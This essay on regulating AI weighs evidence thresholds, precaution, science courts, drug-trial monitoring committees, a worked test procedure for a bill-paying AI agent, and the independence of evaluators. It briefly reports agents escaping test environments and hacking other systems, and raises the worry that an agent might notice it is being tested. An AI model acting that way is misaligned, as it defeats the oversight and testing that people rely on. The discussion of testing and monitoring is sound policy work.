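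How much evidence a restriction needs is still disputed. Bommasani et al. (2024) were right that a burdensome or permanent rule needs more evidence than a light one. But the larger the possible harm, the less evidence a rule needs, so fairly weak evidence can justify even a burdensome or permanent rule if the harm would be large enough.

### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle, in its strongest form, requires regulation of a risky activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that this gives no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. For instance, a regulator that kept Waymo's cars off the road until their safety was certain would have left the driving to people, who have serious crashes more often. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein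 grants that the principle might still do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

The threshold rule avoids the paralysis if C includes the harm the measure itself would do. American regulators made this kind of comparison in the 1970s, when scientists found that nitrites in cured meat can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal, so a ban might have led to deaths. The regulators required producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level without weakening protection against botulism.

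Another worry is that anyone could justify any measure by describing a bad enough disaster. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, and a regulator valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. The threshold for the $5 billion safeguard would fall to one in eight million, and counting future generations would lower it further.

The formula is unreliable at such low probabilities. The chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed will usually be far higher than one in eight million. The safeguard could have a similar chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a technology that would have prevented one, so the regulator cannot tell whether it raises or lowers the risk. The regulator could also make an equally good case for spending the same money on any of thousands of other measures. Before acting on a tiny probability, a regulator should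 ask for evidence of how the harm would happen, and for evidence that the safeguard would reduce the risk by more than its side effects could raise it.

This worry does not apply to most published estimates of AI risk, because they are not tiny. Even the median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 above one in 1,000. Casper and colleagues quote a stronger objection from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of such risks "is not meaningful" without past data to calibrate the predictions. Even if they are right that nobody can calculate the probability, a regulator who accepts the other inputs and rejects the $5 billion safeguard is acting as if it were below the threshold.

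### The record of false alarms and missed harms

If precaution often led to needless rules, we should find many false alarms in past regulation. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report examined 14 hazards, all of them missed harms. One was asbestos, for which the report dates the first clear warning to 1898. The editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

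The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it in a second volume in 2013. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. It counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the feared risk was absent.

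| Hansen and Tickner's finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were American measures against swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms.

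Hansen and Tickner's numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. Counting only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, 4 of 32 cases, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on them, the share would be 36 of 64, or more than half. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticized the first published version of the count for labeling uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

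The way both sets of cases were chosen is a bigger problem. The agency's first report was designed to study warnings that people had ignored. Most of the 88 alleged false alarms came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. Neither set is a random sample of regulatory decisions, so comparing them cannot show which mistake is more common. False alarms are also harder to confirm, because a ban may stop the use that would have shown a product to be safe, whereas a missed harm eventually produces victims.

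Even an accurate count of false alarms would not show whether regulators had chosen well. If a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe meets the threshold for acting, a regulator who acts on every such risk should expect about 999 false alarms for each real catastrophe. Very few false alarms could mean that regulators were waiting too long to act.

A reasonable decision to act can turn out to be a response to a false alarm, as it did with swine flu in 1976. That January, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and earlier new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the program was worth its price as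 long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 7%.

The pandemic never came. Officials suspended the vaccination program in December after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. By then, about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Lawsuits roughly doubled the program's direct cost.

One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer. This would have kept the choice open, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed it. The few officials who considered it during a break thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began.

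## Who should run the tests and issue the verdict

In 1976 David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control, both assessed the threat from swine flu and wrote the memo urging the government to vaccinate everyone. Skeptics could reasonably ask whether the program's chief advocate should also judge the evidence for it. That year, a federal task force was studying a proposal to separate the two jobs.

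### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what journalists called a science court. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the idea to a 1967 article in which Kantrowitz pointed out that decisions about new technology mix scientific questions with moral and political ones, and that governments often have to decide before scientists agree. Governments usually asked a committee of experts, but its members often had settled opinions and seldom had to answer to the public. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

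In 1976, President Ford's administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, that worked out a procedure. Each side would list the factual statements behind its position, and the other side would accept or dispute them. Advocates would then argue over the disputed statements before judges, all scientists from neighboring fields. The final report would list the accepted statements, the disputed statements with the judges' findings, and the statements on which the evidence allowed no finding.

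Kantrowitz (1977) explained in *Science Court Experiment* that the judges in a science court would not recommend what the government should do. They might determine how many cancers a certain dose of radiation would cause, but they would not say how many cancers a country should accept in return for electricity.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values neatly, because choosing which facts to examine is a political decision. They also argued that anyone who knew enough to judge a dispute would have firm views on it, that cross-examination rewards winning rather than finding the truth, and that scientists who dissented from an official ruling could lose their funding. Even so, leaders of 28 scientific organizations had endorsed a trial of the idea by January 1977. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford that month, his administration had other priorities, and the full trial never took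 place.

A science court had its best chance of hearing a real case in Minnesota. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978), a set of news items, reports that the governor proposed such a court to decide whether a 172-mile power line would endanger health. The electricity companies wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers whose land the line would cross wanted it also to consider whether the line was needed and where it should run, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. The governor refused both requests, and the court never met. Two academics who interviewed the farmers concluded that health had never been their main concern. They objected to losing land without their consent, and a finding that the line was harmless would not have answered that objection. Similarly, evidence that an AI agent seldom makes expensive mistakes would not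 satisfy someone who objects to it replacing accountants.

The US Department of Energy used a similar procedure in 1977 to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored the results. Some critics changed their minds when the advocates produced convincing evidence. Kantrowitz thought the procedure worked because the department could require people to take part, which the governor of Minnesota could not.

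### Less disagreement than expected

Allan Mazur, a sociologist who served on the task force, later refereed part of a small science court on the health effects of power lines in New York. In *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), he recalls that the leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the scientists who feared the lines for a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, so the first group rewrote them, and the opponents found the new list much better.

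In several such trials, the two sides turned out to disagree about fewer facts than anyone had thought. Nobody could resolve any of the remaining disputes without more data. Mazur therefore concluded that the court didn't need judges, since they could only report that the answer was unknown. A referee could help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for some AI claims, because the missing data may be easy to produce. If two sides disagree about how often an agent deletes files, an institution that can order a test might settle the matter within weeks. For a catastrophe that nobody can test, Mazur's referee may be the best option.

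Mazur also found that the side losing the political argument always wanted a science court, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. AI developers that are already free to sell their products are on the winning side, so a regulator should not expect them to volunteer for a test that could only worsen their position.

### Committees that watch drug trials

In medicine, a data monitoring committee judges the evidence while a trial is still running. This small group of doctors, statisticians and other experts regularly compares the results for patients on a new treatment with those for the other patients. In a typical company trial, the company and the doctors running the trial do not see this comparison until the end.

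Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, gives an example of why this secrecy matters. Suppose a trial is measuring whether a drug relieves heart failure, and news from another trial leads the first trial's organizers to consider measuring survival instead. If their statistician already knows that patients on the drug are living longer, critics can suspect that this knowledge influenced the change. Most company trials therefore use two statisticians, one to help run the trial and one to analyze the interim results for the committee.

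Data monitoring committees can recommend stopping a trial, but the sponsor or a steering committee decides, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on planning trials. *Data monitoring committees* (DeMets, 2013) lists the grounds for stopping as overwhelming benefit, sufficient harm, futility and information from outside the trial. In 1989, such a committee recommended that the heart-rhythm trial stop giving patients encainide and flecainide.

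The committee and the organizers agree on the stopping criteria beforehand, because checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, a committee that checks five times and stops as soon as a result passes the usual 5% test will wrongly report an effect about 14% of the time. Statisticians developed rules in the 1970s and 1980s to correct for this, for example by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. Ellenberg says a committee may depart from the agreed criteria when something unexpected happens, such as a new side effect. Members who simply doubt that a drug could work so well should have asked for stricter criteria at the start.

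These committees are not always as independent as they should be. The chair of the committee for an important trial of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker later withdrew because it harmed the heart, had substantial financial ties to the company. Public funders can also apply pressure. The US government's heart institute funded the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials, and its staff took part in the monitoring committee's meetings. They refused to let the committee discuss its recommendations in private and at times pressed it over what to recommend. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions.

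US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Companies use these committees in many other trials, partly because they need regulators and doctors to believe the results. An AI developer that can sell its product without a trial has much less reason to accept such a committee.

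### One claim from registration to expiry

A regulator can combine these practices into a procedure for AI. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays other companies' bills, and claims the agent causes serious financial loss in fewer than one in a million tasks.

Before any testing, the company and the regulator put the claim on a public register. The entry defines a task as one instruction from a customer, and a serious loss as a payment of more than $10,000 that the customer did not authorize and cannot recover within 30 days. It also states that the agent may make payments by itself if the test supports the claim, and that otherwise a person must approve every payment above $10,000.

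The limit of one in a million is a political choice, so the regulator or the legislature should set it, not the tester. But smaller choices about measurement can also contain value judgments, as the science court's critics warned. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives a real example from OpenAI's capability tests of its GPT-6 Astra model, in which OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That makes the tests less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to raise a false alarm. Similarly, the billing agent might refuse to pay a genuine bill and leave the customer with a large penalty, and the register should specify beforehand whether that counts as a loss.

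The entry also fixes the size of the test. By the rule of three, 3 million tasks without a serious loss would support the claim at 95% confidence. However, a good agent might be unlucky once. The regulator can allow for this by running more tasks:

| Tasks | Serious losses allowed | Chance that an agent exactly at the limit passes | Chance that an agent ten times safer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0 | 5% | 74% |
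| 4.75 million | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 6.3 million | 2 | 5% | 97% |

To check the middle row, note that an agent exactly at the limit causes an average of 4.75 losses in 4.75 million tasks. Its chance of causing no more than one is

e^(−4.75) × (1 + 4.75) ≈ 0.05

Suppose the regulator chooses a test in which a total of zero or one loss supports the claim and ten or more refute it. An agent at the limit would cause ten or more losses only about 2% of the time. From two to nine, the verdict is "undecided", like the science court's list of statements on which no finding was possible. The register has to include the consequence of an undecided verdict. Here the company made the claim, so a person keeps approving the large payments until the company can support it.

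The regulator assigns a testing organization from an approved list and pays it from a fund to which all developers contribute, because a tester that the company chose and paid would have a reason to please the company. The company and a known critic of the agent can both suggest tasks and object to unrealistic ones, much as advocates would in a science court, but neither sees the final set.

The tester needs the exact version that customers will use, records of everything the agent does, and simulated bank accounts so nobody loses real money. If 1,000 copies run at once and each task takes ten minutes, the test lasts 33 days. The tester also records a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the regulator can check that the company sells the version that passed.

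The people who decide whether a payment was a serious loss see only the bill, the instruction and the payment, without knowing whose agent made it. A program has to do the initial checking, since nobody can read millions of records. To test the program, the tester hides 300 made-up losses among the records. If the program finds all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such losses. The test tasks should also resemble real ones closely enough that the agent does not realize it is being tested.

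A small committee, but not the company, sees the running total. The committee stops the test at the tenth loss, when the claim has already failed. If the count looks bad, the company may not ask for more tasks. Suppose it could start with 3 million tasks, extend the test to 4.75 million after one loss, and then to 6.3 million after two. An agent whose true loss rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test in any single row of the table 5% of the time, but having all three chances would raise that to about 9%.

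The regulator should publish every result, including undecided ones and tests that the company abandons. Otherwise a company could test 14 versions, each exactly at the limit, with a better than even chance that at least one would pass, and then advertise that one. Publishing clean results also matters, because a public record of failures alone makes the whole industry look more dangerous than it is.

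**Expiry.** The verdict lapses after a year, or sooner if the company replaces the underlying model, gives the agent new permissions or sells it to a different kind of customer. Mukundan and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems that judge people. In their "Validity Case", an institution states its claim, gives the evidence and lists the uses it supports. If the justification fails, the institution has to narrow the use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions that relied on it. An agent tested only on domestic bills might keep its permission for those but lose it for foreign ones.

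With this procedure, the company and its critics would know before the test which results would prove each of them wrong. It would not answer every objection. The rate describes ordinary work, so resistance to deliberate fraud needs a separate claim and test.

### What existing bodies can do

Several public bodies already provide, or soon will, parts of this procedure.

| Arrangement | Do developers have to cooperate? | Who does the checking? |
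|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, since August 2026 | Yes | The office or experts it appoints |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, once a year | Independent auditors |
| US voluntary framework | Officially no | The federal government |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | The institute's own staff |

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and ask for corrections, all backed by fines. Martino Lena argues that developers still largely define what counts as safe and which tests are good enough. She proposes a public list of the points in a model's development where developers make these judgments, so that the office can compare their choices. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

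The powers may soon be seriously tested. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the office could have full access to a model on sale but none to a more dangerous one still in development.

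An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will be the first in any US state to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit gives the previous audit's findings a rough expiry date, but developers will release and retire many models between audits. The auditors' instructions will matter more than the schedule. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, a company with an undemanding plan will pass easily. California's similar law does not require such audits. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on that law by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that the state needs to strengthen the organizations that could carry out evaluations.

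The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework giving it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be independent. But in November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is the same kind of weakness as the heart institute's presence in its committee's meetings, because it gives outsiders more reason to wonder whether someone changed a finding, even if nobody did.

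Britain's AI Security Institute has published some of the most detailed tests of leading models, but it depends on companies for access to those models. On September 25, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Anthropic had already released another model, Mythos 5.1, that month without giving the institute early access. The institute has since regained at least some access, as its December reports cover a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But a regulator that relied on the institute's tests would have to accept that another government can delay them.

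Levy and Perl noted that no major jurisdiction has set a numerical limit, so even a tester with excellent access has no agreed way to say that a model has failed.

### Whether anyone acts on a finding

Test results protect people only if someone acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluations by governments, academics and specialist organizations. They contained 1,120 findings about leading models, of which 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no public statement in which the company described a specific, proportionate fix and attributed it to the finding.

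Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the warnings, since a company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce a fix without crediting the outsiders who found the problem. But a regulator cannot check whether a secret repair worked. The study also looked for government responses to a slightly larger set of 211 adverse findings. It found responses to 40 of them, and only one involved binding action. Stephen Casper, the study's first author, had argued for stronger disclosure rules before doing this research.

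The billing agent's register would deal with this by stating the consequence in advance. A regulator could also set a deadline for the developer's reply and have the original tester repeat the test after the fix. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures of this kind, modeled on those used in industries such as food, drugs and aviation.

### How close testers are to the companies

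The people best able to test an advanced model have often worked for a company that builds one. Their experience there is useful, but it also gives others a reason to doubt their verdicts.

One dispute concerns METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee left to join METR. METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and people from the companies are well suited to this work.

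The field is small. The Carnegie report on California's law had 13 authors and five advisers. By the time it appeared, one author had moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another author to the California office that receives companies' incident reports. None of these moves was improper, but a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave few experts to do the testing.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the ties between the industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve testing and research organizations. He argues that many of these organizations share board members, former colleagues and a small set of wealthy donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he lists gaps in the forum's published standard for independence. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the company under review, past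 consulting and pending job offers. The standard is lenient about relatives and friends, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't remove the worry that a tester who gives a harsh verdict will be denied access next time.

Bak-Coleman shows that verdicts could be biased but does not show that any have been. METR has published some judgments unfavorable to companies, such as its finding that Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. A regulator could reduce the risk of bias without excluding experienced people. It could bar testers from taking a job with a company for a year or two after testing its AI, publish their financial and family ties, and assign testing organizations itself so that no company can punish one by refusing to invite it back. It could also give some tests to two organizations with different donors and compare their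 results.

Companies have begun to let testers work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and publish its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publishing.

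Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. METR's team may still learn far more than an outsider could. Its access would be much more dependable if the law guaranteed it and the regulator, rather than the company, decided what had to stay secret.

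### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also learn a lot from employees, who know which questions to ask and which results a company has left out. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages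 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. Companies have secrets that employees should not share, but a company could also use a secrecy rule to punish an employee for telling a tester something embarrassing. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell testers, and the testers may never find out what they missed.

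A written agreement made before the test would prevent some of these disputes. It could name the employees who may speak to the tester, list the few subjects they must not discuss, and let the tester interview staff without a manager present. If the company later accused an employee of saying too much, someone outside the company could compare the conversation with the agreement. An engineer could then safely tell the tester that the billing agent had once paid the same bill 400 times in an internal trial.

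### Verdicts based on secret evidence

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, describes the withdrawal as part of a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

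Someone who knows only the two dates cannot tell what the government learned in those 19 days. The models may have been safe all along, Anthropic may have fixed a real danger, or the government may have decided to tolerate one. Each explanation would lead another developer to prepare differently for its next release and give the public a different reason to trust or distrust the next order.

Some evidence has to stay secret. A full account of how a model broke into a network or helped someone design a pathogen could serve as instructions. But a regulator can keep the method secret and still publish the claim, the limit, the result and what the developer changed. It could say, for example, that a model completed a restricted task in 12 of 40 attempts when the limit was two, and in one of 40 after the developer added a filter. Other developers would then know what standard they had to meet,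 without anyone learning how to do the task.

The developer also needs a way to challenge evidence that the public cannot see. In some British national security cases, a special advocate (a lawyer with security clearance) sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, usually without being able to discuss it with them afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly appoint cleared technical experts to argue for and against a finding. Critics who believe a regulator has been too lenient would need a cleared expert on their side too, because a developer has no reason to challenge a verdict in its favor.

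A reviewer can also publish a useful conclusion without releasing the evidence behind it, as METR did with its criticism of Anthropic's monitoring. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know that a second organization has looked at the evidence.

A regulator can also let others check a secret verdict later. On the day of the decision, it would seal the evidence, publish the file's digital fingerprint so that nobody could alter the file unnoticed, and set a date for opening it. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. Evidence about a repaired flaw could follow a similar schedule, while evidence about weapons might stay sealed for decades, with a court or legislative committee periodically checking whether the secrecy was still justified.
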